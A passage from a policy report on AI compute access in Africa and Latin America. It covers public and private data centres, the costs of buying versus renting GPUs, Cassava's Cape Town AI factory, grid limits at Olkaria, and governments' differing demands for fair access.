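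If the companies did build the data centre, Argentina would have far more AI computing power on its territory than Brazil or Mexico plan to buy, at little direct public cost. Most of that computing power would probably serve OpenAI's customers in other countries. Argentine universities would have no special right to use it unless the government negotiated one, as Chile hopes to do. The 30-year guarantee could also make it harder for a later government to change the terms, for example by raising the data centre's taxes to pay for public research.

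Argentina has a public supercomputer, Clementina XXI, which the previous government installed at the national weather service in 2023. Lenovo, the Chinese supplier, built it with accelerators from the American company Intel. Milei's approach adds private data centres but gives researchers no clear way to get more public computing capacity.

Uruguay, which has an AI strategy for 2024 to 2030, has both kinds of infrastructure on a smaller scale. Its researchers share a national cluster, ClusterUY, housed in a data centre owned by the state telecoms company. In 2024, Google began building a data centre in Canelones at a cost of more than $850 million. That is more than a country of 3.5 million people would probably spend on public computing, but the investment does not by itself give Uruguayan researchers the right to use the machines.

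Mexico comes closest to treating dependence as a problem. It wants a public machine and its own staff, though it also welcomes foreign suppliers and private customers. Argentina relies on attracting foreign investment. Chile combines these approaches, with public money for technological independence and incentives for the foreign companies its researchers would rely on. Colombia wants both public computing centres and private hyperscale ones, but has not yet explained how much of its computing power should come from each.

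These differences would make it harder to negotiate as a region. For example, a rule that restricted huge private data centres but exempted public research computers would threaten Argentina's whole approach, while Mexico could accept it and might even benefit if it freed up chips.

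## Would owning machines end the dependence on foreign suppliers?

Owning machines would reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers but not end it. A cloud provider abroad can close a customer's account in minutes. Foreign suppliers can still refuse to sell new chips, spare parts or software updates to a government that owns its machines, but those machines will probably keep working for months or years. Brazil and Mexico are willing to pay for that extra time. Whether it is good value depends on what renting costs, how busy the machines are and whether there is enough electricity to run them.

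### The case for owning

One reason to own machines is to secure access when GPUs are scarce. Cloud providers then have good reason to serve their largest customers first, and few of those are African or Latin American. Hardy Pemhiwa, chief executive of the pan-African company Cassava Technologies, told TechCentral that unless Africans invested their own money, "we can't expect others to go first".

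Renters in Africa also face obstacles beyond the list price. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Train*, point out that cloud providers usually want a bank card, while only about 4% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021. Providers also charge in dollars, so when the naira falls, a Nigerian start-up's bill in naira immediately rises. A local provider could accept mobile money and naira, but it would still need to recover the dollar cost of its chips.

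A machine at home also gives a government more legal control, especially if the owner is domestic too. Running it teaches engineers skills they would not learn by renting. But Manouan and colleagues warn that sub-Saharan Africa is short of engineers with these skills, so a government that buys a machine too early may struggle to use it. Mexico's solution is to train its staff in Barcelona before Coatlicue arrives.

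### The case for renting

The best argument for renting is that an owner pays for a machine even when nobody is using it, and the machine quickly becomes outdated. Côte d'Ivoire's supercomputer, installed in 2018, has 24 Nvidia K80s, which date from 2014. Old chips are slow, and some of the software that makes language models efficient won't run on them. A renter can switch to newer chips. Old chips can still do useful work, such as running smaller models, but they can't support a country's most ambitious projects for long.

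Manouan and colleagues also argue that governments short of money for healthcare and food should not buy machines without a solid business plan. They compared the costs of buying and renting for a four-person research team that needs one server with eight GPUs. If the GPUs are H100s, the server costs $300,000 to $500,000, and electricity, support and staff bring the three-year total to between $800,000 and $1 million. Renting eight H100s costs $17 to $98 an hour. If the team used them 70% of the time, it would pay $310,000 to $1.8 million over three years.

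The researchers conclude that renting is generally cheaper, but their range is so wide that it could support either choice. Average rental prices narrow the range. In May 2026, one H100 cost $7.32 an hour worldwide and $13.55 in Africa, according to a price-tracking company quoted in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). The $3 assumed in earlier examples is near the cheap end of the market.

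| Eight H100s for three years | Cost |
|---|---|
| Buy and run | $0.8–1.0 million |
| Rent at the cheapest price, 70% use | $0.3 million |
| Rent at the world average, 70% use | $1.1 million |
| Rent at the African average, 70% use | $2.0 million |
| Reserve for all three years, at 30–60% below the world average | $0.6–1.1 million |

At 70% use, owning becomes cheaper than renting once the rental price passes about $6 per GPU-hour. At 35% use, the threshold is about $12. So a team that can get the cheapest prices should rent, and one that has to pay African prices should consider buying if it can keep the server busy.

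Owning looks better at a national scale, because staff account for $360,000 to $600,000 of the three-year cost and the same engineers could look after dozens of servers. Manouan and colleagues extend their conclusion to whole countries without allowing for this. They also leave out two things that count against owning, the cost of borrowing and the risk of delays like those in Brazil's tender. They deliberately exclude control, data security and dependence on one vendor, which are the main reasons governments give for wanting their own machines.

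The high African price may be a reason to build computing capacity there. The price-tracking company attributes the price to limited supply and expensive energy, but energy can account for only a small part of it. At an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, an accelerator that needs 2.5 kilowatts costs 50 cents an hour to power, while the gap between the African and world prices is more than $6 an hour. More machines in Africa, whether public or private, could therefore bring prices down.

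### Would the machines sit idle?

Cassava's experience suggests that demand exists. Its "AI factory" in Cape Town has more than 2,000 GPUs. An executive at a Cassava subsidiary said its AI factories had filled up sooner than expected (Bannier, 2026, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*). *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026), citing Bloomberg, also describes the Cape Town site as full. Cassava is looking for investors, so it has an interest in reporting strong demand.

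Before the site opened, a UN-led coalition also documented demand for 7 million GPU-hours for training AI models in Africa, according to Manouan and colleagues. If that is a year's demand, about 1,140 GPUs could meet it at 70% use, which is fewer than Cassava already has in Cape Town. Running models would add to that demand, but 1,140 is far below the 40,000 GPUs that Cassava hopes to have across Africa by 2030. Ziaad Suleman, who runs its South African business, told Bannier that there was "no point in just having the GPUs for the sake of it".

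A full machine may still be out of reach for the people whom national strategies want to help. Brainstorm's *Bringing AI to Africa* (2025) reports a survey by Zindi, a network of 11,000 African data scientists. Only 1% had GPUs on their premises, and another 4% could afford to rent them, with a budget of about $1,000 a month. At the average African price, that budget buys 74 hours on one H100. One pass through the Swahili text in the first section's example would use almost half of those hours.

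Governments could pay for researchers' computing time without buying a machine. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Cassava Technologies and Rockefeller Foundation Expand Access to Artificial Intelligence Computing* (2025) announced a similar arrangement, under which some of the foundation's grantees in eight African countries would use Cassava's computers. This approach is consistent with Compute Forecast's opinion piece *South Africa Should Think Twice Before Chasing AI Data Centers*, which argues that a country gains more from what its companies do with compute than from hosting it. The argument is good on economic growth but doesn't address the risk of a foreign government cutting off access.

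### Cassava's AI factory, layer by layer

Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, runs data centres and a fibre network across much of Africa. In March 2025, the company planned to have Nvidia technology running in South Africa by June, starting with 3,000 GPUs, according to Semafor's *Cassava Technologies to deploy Nvidia software in South Africa* (2025). ITWeb reported that the Cape Town site was still about to open in May 2026. It opened about a year late and has so far fallen short of its planned size.

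Cassava calls its AI factories "sovereign" because they keep data and computing in Africa. But the Cape Town site depends on many other organisations, and some of them could interrupt its service much faster than others. The times below are rough estimates based on how data centres generally work, because Cassava's contracts aren't public.

| Layer | Who provides it | Who could interrupt it | How fast |
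|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Africa Data Centres | The landlord; South African courts and regulators | Weeks to months |
| Power | The grid, with diesel backup | The grid operator; fuel suppliers | Hours to days, once backup fuel runs out |
| Owner | Cassava | Its managers | Minutes for one customer |
| Chips | Nvidia | Nvidia; the US government | New orders at once; installed chips over several years |
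| Software | Nvidia and Rafay Systems | Either company; the US government | Minutes to months, depending on licences and remote access |
| Maintenance | Cassava and its suppliers | Anyone with remote control; parts suppliers | Minutes for a shutdown; months for a lack of parts |
| Law | South Africa and the United Kingdom | Courts and governments | The same day for sanctions; months for most court cases |

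Cassava's GPUs are at Africa Data Centres' Atlantic Hills site, outside Cape Town. Africa Data Centres has been part of Cassava, but in February 2026 the South African investment fund Stanlib won approval to take joint control of Africa Data Centres' South African business. Capacity's *STANLIB wins approval for Cassava Africa Data Centres acquisition* (2026) reports that Stanlib may later seek full control. If Stanlib gained it, Cassava would be a tenant in another company's building.

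The data-centre company has also been building a 12-megawatt solar farm near Bloemfontein, mainly for a different Cape Town site and future ones in Johannesburg. Daily Maverick's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa’s AI factories* (2026) explains that operators send such power to their data centres over the national grid. A private solar farm therefore offers no protection if the grid fails, so operators keep diesel generators for outages.

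Cassava Technologies (2025) lists Nvidia, Google, the British government's development investor and its American counterpart, DFC, among its shareholders. These shareholders probably can't cut off a customer's access, but they could make it harder for Cassava to expand. The more immediate problem for South Africa's government is that a private company owns the machine, so the government has no automatic right to computing time when the machine is full.

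**Chips.** A US export ban could stop the next shipment but would not remove the GPUs already in Cape Town. Switching to another local provider wouldn't necessarily help with future supply. Moyo (2026), in *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*, describes a second South African AI cloud that also uses Nvidia chips. (Its announced speed is 7,200 petaflops, the same as Brazil's planned machine, from only about 400 GPUs, so the figure is presumably for 4-bit numbers.)

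Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* describes a platform that uses Nvidia's tools for building and running AI applications, and names Rafay Systems, an American maker of cloud-management software, as a partner. Since October 2026, Cassava has offered Nvidia's Nemotron language models from its own machines. Cassava could keep running models stored in Cape Town if Nvidia stopped supporting them, but without security fixes and updates they would gradually become harder to use safely.

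Remote access is a bigger danger because it can take effect in minutes. Daily Maverick notes, of data centres in general, that a technician in Seattle can reboot a server in Cape Town. Cassava may well keep such access under South African control.

Semafor says Cassava is headquartered in the United Kingdom, and ITWeb reports that the parent of its data-centre business is an English company. British courts and sanctions could therefore affect a machine in Cape Town. American law affects Cassava mainly through its suppliers.

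If the South African government bought the whole machine, it would control access, and British law would matter much less. But the chips, most of the software and many of the spare parts would still come from the same companies. Public ownership therefore protects against an owner suddenly refusing service, but not against a slow loss of supplies. To keep the machine running longer as supplies dwindle, a government could store spare parts and insist on permanent software licences and control over remote updates, as Brazil's tender does.

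### Training a national model in Brazil or Mexico

Countries don't need a huge machine to train a large language model of their own. Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, estimated what it would cost Brazil or Mexico to train a model on about 10 trillion tokens. They assumed a total of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the amount used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model from December 2024. Their formula for the number of accelerators is:

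Accelerators = total FLOP ÷ (training time in seconds × peak speed × 0.552)

The last number means that the chips achieve about 55% of their peak speed. The researchers compared the H100 with the older A100, and a 90-day training run with a 150-day one:

| | H100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed assumed | 2 petaflops (8-bit) | 0.312 petaflops (16-bit) |
| Price per chip | $33,000 | $12,000 |
| Chips needed for 90 days | 350 | 2,240 |
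| Chips needed for 150 days | 210 | 1,340 |
| Total cost, 90 days | $14 million | $32–33 million |
| Total cost, 150 days | $8 million | $19–20 million |

Each A100 is cheaper to buy, but this job costs more with A100s because it takes more than six times as many chips. Electricity costs less than $400,000 in every case. None of the options needs more than 1.5 megawatts, so an ordinary industrial park could supply the power. The researchers suggest that governments with few chips should accept longer training runs.

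These cost estimates are too low. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its model on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, while the formula gives about 760,000. With DeepSeek's reported figure and the researchers' prices, a 90-day run would need about 1,290 chips and cost $55 million, just above the $52 million they consider affordable. A 150-day run would cost about $33 million. The researchers mention a 16% import duty in Brazil, but their totals for Brazil and Mexico are almost identical, so they seem to have left it out. They count only hardware and electricity, not staff, data or failed experiments.

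The main conclusion still holds. Coatlicue's budget is about six times the higher figure. Syed and colleagues report that the Indian company Sarvam trained two models on 4,096 H100s for roughly $30 million.

Renting is cheaper than owning for training a single model. At $3 per GPU-hour, renting enough time to repeat DeepSeek's training run would cost about $8 million. Buying makes sense if a government has years of further work for the chips.

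Malagon and colleagues aimed for a "usable" model, meaning one good enough for education, legal reasoning, administration and local languages, which public bodies could inspect and adapt. It did not have to compete with the best in the world. They chose DeepSeek-V3 as the standard partly because it scored within about ten percentage points of GPT-4o, then a leading American model, on a general quality index. They did not test whether DeepSeek-V3 could do any of these public tasks well.

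Training a model has since become more affordable, but it is harder to justify now that governments can download open models much better than DeepSeek-V3. Syed and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning one can take as little as eight GPUs for a week, and Latam-GPT cost about $550,000 in total. If Brazil spent $33 million to match a model from 2024, the result would be worse at most tasks than an open model it could have downloaded for free.

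A government still has good reasons to train a model from scratch. It would know exactly what data went into the model, and its engineers could train another if foreign companies stopped publishing theirs. But the engineers could get much of the same experience by training a smaller model.

### Olkaria and the limits of the grid

Electricity matters little for a machine with a few hundred GPUs but becomes a serious obstacle at Cassava's planned scale. Boyd Chislett, a Cassava executive, said in November 2026 that Africa would need over 100 megawatts to run 40,000 GPUs (Tredger, 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*). Cassava sells data-centre space and would benefit from more investment in it, but the estimate is plausible. It works out at 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, slightly above the 1.5 to 2.3 kilowatts that Syed and colleagues' figures imply for an H100, and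 newer chips use more power.

All the data centres in East Africa together used about 30 megawatts in 2025, and Rwanda's power stations can produce only about 406 megawatts. According to Baker McKenzie's *The megawatt and the token* (2026), electricity now takes longer to arrange for an African data centre than anything else, including money and chips.

A data centre planned in Kenya was too big for the country's grid. In 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced the $1 billion project at Olkaria, which has large geothermal power stations. It was meant to host a new Microsoft cloud region for East Africa. According to allAfrica, Sandy Okoth, an official at Kenya's investment agency, said it would have started with 100 megawatts and grown to 1,000. Kenya was producing about 3,000 megawatts and using 2,400 at peak times.

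Okoth said the project would have used more than half the country's power, though by his own figures it would have used a third of production. Still, Kenya had only 600 megawatts to spare at peak times, so it could not have supplied the full project without building more power stations. It could probably have supplied the first 100 megawatts.

The talks broke down over who would bear the risk. Okoth said that G42 wanted government guarantees for the expansion, which would have left taxpayers liable if the project failed. Awonusi (2026) reports in *The grid inside the grid* that negotiations had stalled by May 2026 over guaranteed payments for capacity, which would have committed Kenya to paying for computing power whether or not anyone used it. By June, allAfrica had reported that the project had not gone ahead, and in August Africa Confidential called it suspended.

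A larger electricity grid would have made the expansion less risky, and the companies might then have asked Kenya for a smaller purchase commitment. Kenya's refusal was reasonable, since a government that promises to buy a foreign company's computing power for years takes on much of the cost of owning a machine without controlling it.

The government has since turned to cheaper electricity at off-peak times and rules that let companies buy power directly from private producers. Others at the same event in Kenya suggested building small data centres next to power stations to avoid some of the wait for new power lines. Awonusi warns that private power deals can still leave the public worse off if data centres take up scarce grid capacity. He wants operators to pay for new power stations and power lines, and to give local people access to the computers.

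Renting machines abroad avoids this problem because another country supplies the electricity. It also lets a government start small and stop when it likes.

### Water and emissions

The environmental cost of owning depends mostly on where the machine is. Syed and colleagues modelled a cluster of 1,024 H100s in several countries, using the average emissions of each national grid:

| Location | Tonnes of CO₂ a year |
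|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 14,330 |
| India | 13,795 |
| United Arab Emirates | 9,624 |
| Kenya | 1,964 |
| Oregon, United States (rented) | 1,647 |
| Sweden (rented) | 412 |

Moving Bangladesh's work to Sweden would cut emissions by 97%. Kenya has much less to gain because about 90% of its electricity is already clean, and its cluster would emit only slightly more than one in Oregon. Kenya's cluster would also use up to 13.7 million litres of water a year for evaporative cooling, compared with 34.3 million in the Emirates. Immersion cooling, which places the computers in a special liquid, could cut water use in the Emirates by about 98%.

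These are estimates for hypothetical clusters, and national averages can mislead for very large projects. Kenya's grid could run 1,024 GPUs without changing much, but a 1,000-megawatt data centre would need new power stations, and its emissions would depend on what kind Kenya built. South Africa and Egypt, where Cassava has started, are worse locations than Kenya. Syed and colleagues group both with countries that have scarce water and high-carbon electricity.

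They recommend that countries with little demand share regional data centres. Manouan and colleagues similarly conclude that African governments should rent for now, build modular sites with renewable power over the next one to three years, and eventually pool their machines. Their model is EuroHPC, through which 36 European countries share supercomputers with a budget of about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. They calculate that a budget of that size would take about 17% of the $60 billion AI fund that African governments have proposed but still have to raise.

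A shared site in a country with clean electricity, such as Kenya, would be cheaper and greener than dozens of national ones. A treaty could also guarantee each member country a share of the computing time, which is more than a cloud contract usually offers. But for every member except the host, the machines would still be in a foreign country, and the host would control the site and its electricity.

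## What do these governments mean by fair access?

African and Latin American governments that ask for fair access to AI may mean any of six things: enough computing power for basic needs, a share that matches their population, equal treatment by suppliers, protection against being cut off, a vote on the rules, or a return for the data, labour and minerals their people supply. Joint declarations and UN speeches often combine these demands without distinguishing them, but meeting one doesn't necessarily meet the others.

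| Demand | What would satisfy it | Would time on foreign-owned machines be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum for basic needs | Affordable computing time for universities, hospitals and start-ups | Yes |
| A population share | Computing power in line with the number of people | Only if the share is of computing time |
| Equal treatment | The same prices, delivery times and export rules for every buyer | Yes |
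| Freedom from cut-off | Domestic machines with spare parts, or an enforceable promise of supply | Only with such a promise |
| A vote on the rules | A vote in a body that makes binding rules | No |
| A return for what people supply | Payment, computing time or local processing | Yes, as payment in kind |

### A minimum for basic needs

The Global AI Summit on Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the clearest demand for a minimum level of access. It lists 52 countries as signatories, along with the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that promotes digital projects. At the summit in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025, the signatories promised universities, research centres and start-ups "affordable high-performance computing". They also promised "sovereign" machines to serve every region of the continent and a fast network to connect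 regional data centres. They didn't define "affordable" or say how much computing time anyone would get.

A modest minimum of compute would be cheap to provide. Few of the 11,000 African data scientists in the Zindi network can afford GPUs. Giving each of them 33 H100-hours a month, enough for one pass through the Swahili text in the first section's example, would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours a year. That would cost $13 million at $3 an hour, or $59 million at the average African price. About 710 GPUs could supply those hours if they were busy 70% of the time, and Cassava already has more than 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town.

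The signatories proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would use public, private and philanthropic money to pay for infrastructure, companies, training and research. That is 200 times the size of the two funds in AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap combined. A quarter of the money, if spent on AI clusters, would buy about 300,000 accelerators at the $50,000 each assumed earlier. At 2.5 kilowatts per accelerator, they would need 750 megawatts, more than Kenya's spare capacity at peak times.

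The declaration doesn't specify who will pay into the fund, how much each contributor owes or when it will open. No government or donor seems to have announced a contribution since. *Africa's AI Declaration Is A Good Start*, published by CIO Africa, praises the declaration's ambition but calls it "very, very fluffy in parts", a criticism that fits the fund.

A second fund may come from the United Nations. In July 2026, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting in Geneva open to all member states, Secretary-General António Guterres said he would soon recommend a Global Fund for AI to build "skills, data and affordable computing power everywhere". The Group of 77 and China (2026), a coalition of developing countries represented by Uruguay, also wants money for infrastructure and skills, but it asks for "voluntary" financing, so even the governments that would benefit are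 not asking that rich countries be required to pay.

### A share that matches population

Mohamed Menfi, the head of Libya's Presidential Council, told the Geneva meeting that Africa had 1.4 billion people but fewer than 2% of the world's data centres, and called this evidence of an unfair distribution of resources. (The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session, gives Africa's share of the world's population as 10%, but 1.4 billion people would be about 17%.) The African Union's continental strategy makes a similar comparison.

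Menfi and the African Union use population to show the size of the gap, and neither asks for 17% of the world's computing power. That share would be out of reach. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to a UN scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Even if Africa had all the rest, its share would be only about 10%.

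Population could still be a useful way to divide a common pool, but small countries might object. Suppose a fund bought 10 million GPU-hours a year for the African Union's 55 members. An equal split would give each country about 182,000 hours, enough to keep 21 GPUs running all year. A split by population would give Nigeria about 1.5 million hours and Lesotho about 15,000, not enough to keep two GPUs running all year. Lesotho could hardly do anything ambitious with that, but an equal split would give each person in Lesotho about 100 times as much compute as each Nigerian.

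### Equal treatment by suppliers

BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and China, adopted a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Its leaders declared that all countries "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". They called for international cooperation to give countries access to AI technology and "critical components", which presumably include chips. They also objected to technical standards that keep small companies and developing economies out of the market.

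The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which China and Zambia founded in 2024, goes slightly further. Zambia's representative said on the group's behalf at the Geneva meeting that all countries have an equal right to design AI as well as use it.

A supplier could satisfy a demand for equal treatment by charging every customer the same price and putting them all in the same queue. That would help African renters a great deal, since renting an H100 costs them almost twice the world average. An exporting government would have to apply the same licensing rules to every country. But equal treatment doesn't give anyone the money to buy GPUs, so a university in Malawi could face the same prices and rules as a laboratory in California and still have none.

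### Freedom from cut-off

The Group of Friends also wants states to keep global supply chains stable and refrain from "unilateral economic measures" that break international law or the UN Charter. It presumably has in mind measures like an American ban on chip sales to Africa. But the condition about international law greatly weakens the request, because the United States defends its export controls as legitimate national security measures. China has its own reason to support this language, since it is the main target of those controls.

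At the G20 (2025) summit in Johannesburg that November, leaders wanted supplies of critical minerals to withstand "unilateral trade measures inconsistent with WTO Rules". Their passage on AI encouraged access to computing power in Africa but included no similar protection for chips. If governments followed the text, Africa's mineral exports would have more protection than its accelerator imports.

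A foreign government can withhold AI models as well as chips, so a country with its own data centre can still lose access to a model that runs in someone else's. According to Tanner and colleagues' reading list, Kerry wrote in July 2026 that a Trump administration embargo on the latest models from Anthropic, an American AI developer, had hurt hopes of exporting American AI.

None of these texts contains the details that a promise of supply would need. For example, a supplier country could agree to let an outside panel hear disputes and to give two years' notice before it stopped selling spare parts, so that buyers had time to find replacements. Without such a promise, governments have to protect themselves, for example by finding more than one supplier. African leaders took this approach in May 2026, when they adopted a "third path" at the Africa Forward Summit. People Daily's *Forward Summit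 declaration* (2026) describes it as a way to reduce dependence on concentrated technological powers. Kenya held the summit with France, so the path seems to involve finding more foreign partners rather than doing without them.

### A vote on the rules

Most of these groups want a bigger role in AI governance, as does the African Union in its continental strategy. BRICS leaders want AI governance to have the United Nations "at its core", and the Group of 77 and China calls the UN the most legitimate and inclusive forum. This would suit Africa and Latin America because African, Latin American and Caribbean countries have 87 of the 193 votes (45%) in the General Assembly, while Africa and Latin America have only about 3% of the world's computing power.

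The demand responds to a real problem. A speaker at one session in Geneva cited the UN panel's finding that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, play no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance (United Nations). Attendance in Geneva was much better, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

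Delegates had nothing to vote on at the Dialogue, which Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes as a discussion forum with no binding outputs. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote the summary, and governments did not negotiate its text. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says the process can't impose binding constraints on the United States or China. The process could help other countries agree on shared terms and ways of reporting incidents, which Costa Rica wants by 2027.

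A vote would satisfy this demand only if the body holding it could decide something important, such as who may buy chips or what safety tests a model must pass. Governments that want such a vote also disagree about how to use it. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, said that voluntary principles were not enough and that AI systems must not determine "their own growth path" outside human authority. El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, said that the challenge was to build trust in technological progress, not to slow it. Dlamini's position is closer to supporting binding limits, though he did not propose any on compute.

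### A return for data, labour and minerals

Menfi compared data to natural resources and said that Africans refused to let others exploit either unless Africa benefited. BRICS leaders want protection against "exploitative data extraction" and mechanisms for "fair remuneration", mainly through copyright. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries may come to depend on foreign AI trained on their own national data.

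This is hard to turn into a payment. Suppose an AI company with $10 billion in revenue paid 1% of it to the people who supplied its training text, in proportion to how much they supplied. If African languages made up 0.1% of the text, their speakers would share $100,000. A fee for each use of rare, high-quality data might raise more, because developers who want to serve Swahili or Yoruba speakers have few alternatives. But much of the valuable data isn't ready to sell. Lesotho's deputy prime minister told the meeting that many African countries have plenty of data, but not in an organised form that AI developers can use.

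Governments want more of their minerals processed at home. In Johannesburg, G20 leaders welcomed a voluntary framework that promotes local processing and preserves each country's right to use its own resources. The framework covers minerals for every industry. Raw materials are a tiny part of the price of an accelerator, so a better deal on minerals could fund schools or power stations but would not by itself give a country much influence over chips.

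Labour gets the least attention. BRICS leaders discuss job losses and working conditions but do not ask for a return for the workers who label data and rate the answers of AI models. Those workers have a strong case for one. TIME reported in 2023 that Kenyans working through a contractor had labelled disturbing text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. Higher wages and psychological support would meet these workers' demand more directly than a national supercomputer would.

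### Where the demands conflict

A shared regional computer could meet the demand for a minimum level of access without giving most member countries any control over it. If Kenya hosted one for East Africa, researchers in Burundi could get regular computing time, but Burundi's government would depend on Kenya instead of an American company. Some officials would accept that. A speaker from the Inter-American Development Bank said in Geneva that technological sovereignty "is not about doing everything alone" but about coordination, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

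Chatham House also recommends "compute coalitions", in which countries pool their machines and expertise, but its examples from these regions are less convincing than the idea. One is Brazil's budget for joint research projects, which does not create a shared pool of machines. Another is Africa's "AI factory", which appears to be Cassava's private business.

Donated cloud credits widen access quickly, and for a start-up with no GPUs they are much better than nothing, but they can deepen dependence on the provider. For example, a Kenyan start-up with $5,000 of free credits might build its product with one provider's storage, databases and AI tools. When the credits run out, it would have to pay that provider's prices or spend months moving to another, so the provider gains a customer at little cost. A government could reduce this risk by spreading the credits over several providers and favouring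 software that runs on all of them.

The demands about data also conflict. The Group of Friends wants "non-discriminatory access to data, especially learning data", meaning data for training AI. If African governments made their data free to everyone, a small company in Lagos could train a better model, but so could Google. If they charged everyone, the company in Lagos might be unable to afford it. Licences that are free for local developers but not for large foreign companies could avoid both problems, although they would be discriminatory.

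The Africa Declaration is also hard to reconcile with equal treatment, because its signatories want an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, which favours local suppliers over foreign ones. This preference is defensible, since a young industry may need protection from much larger competitors. But American officials could make a similar argument for serving their own companies first when chips are scarce.

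### The digital colonialism argument

Some critics see these complaints as parts of a single system. Before the Geneva meeting, two civil society coalitions argued that AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development" in a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital rights organisation. The coalitions wrote that a handful of American and Chinese corporations controlled over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. That is close to the UN panel's figures for the two countries.

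The argument is that AI resembles colonial trade, in which colonies exported raw materials and bought back manufactured goods. Today, poorer countries supply data, minerals and low-paid labour. Foreign companies turn these into far more valuable AI models and sell access to the same countries. The profits pay for more chips, so the companies' lead grows. Local businesses and ministries build their work around foreign products, which makes switching harder. Foreign governments also decide what the companies may sell.

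Dependence can develop even when everyone acts in good faith and the products are good. A cheap, excellent service may create more dependence than a bad one, since it leaves local competitors with fewer customers. The critics' main concern is who will be able to build, change or refuse the technology in ten years, so pointing out that people in Nairobi or Bogotá like using ChatGPT does not fully answer them.

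Business groups reply that foreign companies are widening access. AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) argues that businesses are investing and forming partnerships to reach more people. There is good evidence for this. Latam-GPT relied on Meta's model and Amazon's machines, and without foreign cloud companies Qhala might have had no computing power. The statement also argues that governments should help with policies that expand access to compute and data.

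The comparison with colonialism also has limits. Colonial powers used force, whereas Kenya was able to refuse Microsoft and G42's terms for the Olkaria data centre. Unlike exported copper, text used to train a foreign model is still available to the country it came from, which can use it to train a model of its own.

Most people in both regions would have less access to AI if foreign companies left, so the reply is convincing about the present. It is weaker about the future, because governments would have little say if those companies changed their terms. The colonialism argument is strongest where companies receive something scarce, such as cheap electricity or a 30-year tax guarantee, without having to offer local researchers anything in return. Chile's plan to ask data-centre operators for computing time is a practical answer to that problem.

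The critics and the governments do not always agree. The joint statement blames Chinese corporations as well as American ones. BRICS leaders warn that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) could create "new forms of technological dependence" if a few actors control it, but they name no country. China, which has the most AI computing power after the United States, belongs to BRICS and speaks alongside the Group of 77.

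### What governments pay and negotiate for

Governments have put the most money into domestic computing infrastructure, which gives them some protection if they lose access to foreign compute, and far less into sharing. Brazil's budget for sharing computing infrastructure with developing countries is about a nineteenth of the estimated cost of its Macaíba supercomputer.

Governments have also put diplomatic effort into getting help with skills and infrastructure. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency. Most other groups put safety first. This ranking is a good guide to what many governments will ask for first in a negotiation, though it doesn't mean that they reject safety.

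The results so far are non-binding promises. In Johannesburg, G20 leaders launched an AI for Africa Initiative that relies on "voluntary contributions of technical and financial resources". The United States, home of the most important chip companies, boycotted the summit. It did endorse the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi that February, as did China and 88 other countries. But on access to compute, the endorsers only "take note" of a charter that is "voluntary and non-binding". Twelve African countries, including Kenya and Egypt, endorsed the declaration, but South Africa, Nigeria, Argentina and Uruguay are not listed as endorsers.

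Some Latin American governments are instead trying to secure supplies by joining a US-led group. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, at its June 2026 summit. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department plans to spend between $1 million and $50 million on each of three related projects, starting with a pilot to speed up shipments at Panama's ports. China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and in July 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Either group might give its members better access, but it would be favouring allies, which is almost the opposite of treating countries equally.

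The demand for a return on data has some legislative support, such as Nigeria's bill on data compensation. Demands for population-based shares and for a return for data workers appear in speeches and statistics but have no budget, formula or negotiating text. Governments have worked hard for a voice at the UN but have not yet won a vote on binding rules. They will have another chance in May 2027, when the Dialogue meets in New York for the last session of its current mandate.

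## Which limits on compute would reach these countries?

Governments and researchers have proposed at least five designs for limits on compute, and a country might hardly notice one of them and strongly oppose another. A high limit on training compute would affect almost no current African or Latin American plans, but a low one would ban the larger national language models that Brazil or Mexico could afford to train. A strict rule on unmonitored clusters could bring inspectors to a university that owns a single new server.

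| Design | How governments would enforce it | Whom it would affect first |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Developers report large training runs; inspectors check how they use their chips | Companies training the largest models |
| Cap on chips per country | The exporting government counts the chips it licenses for each country | Countries with very large private data centres |
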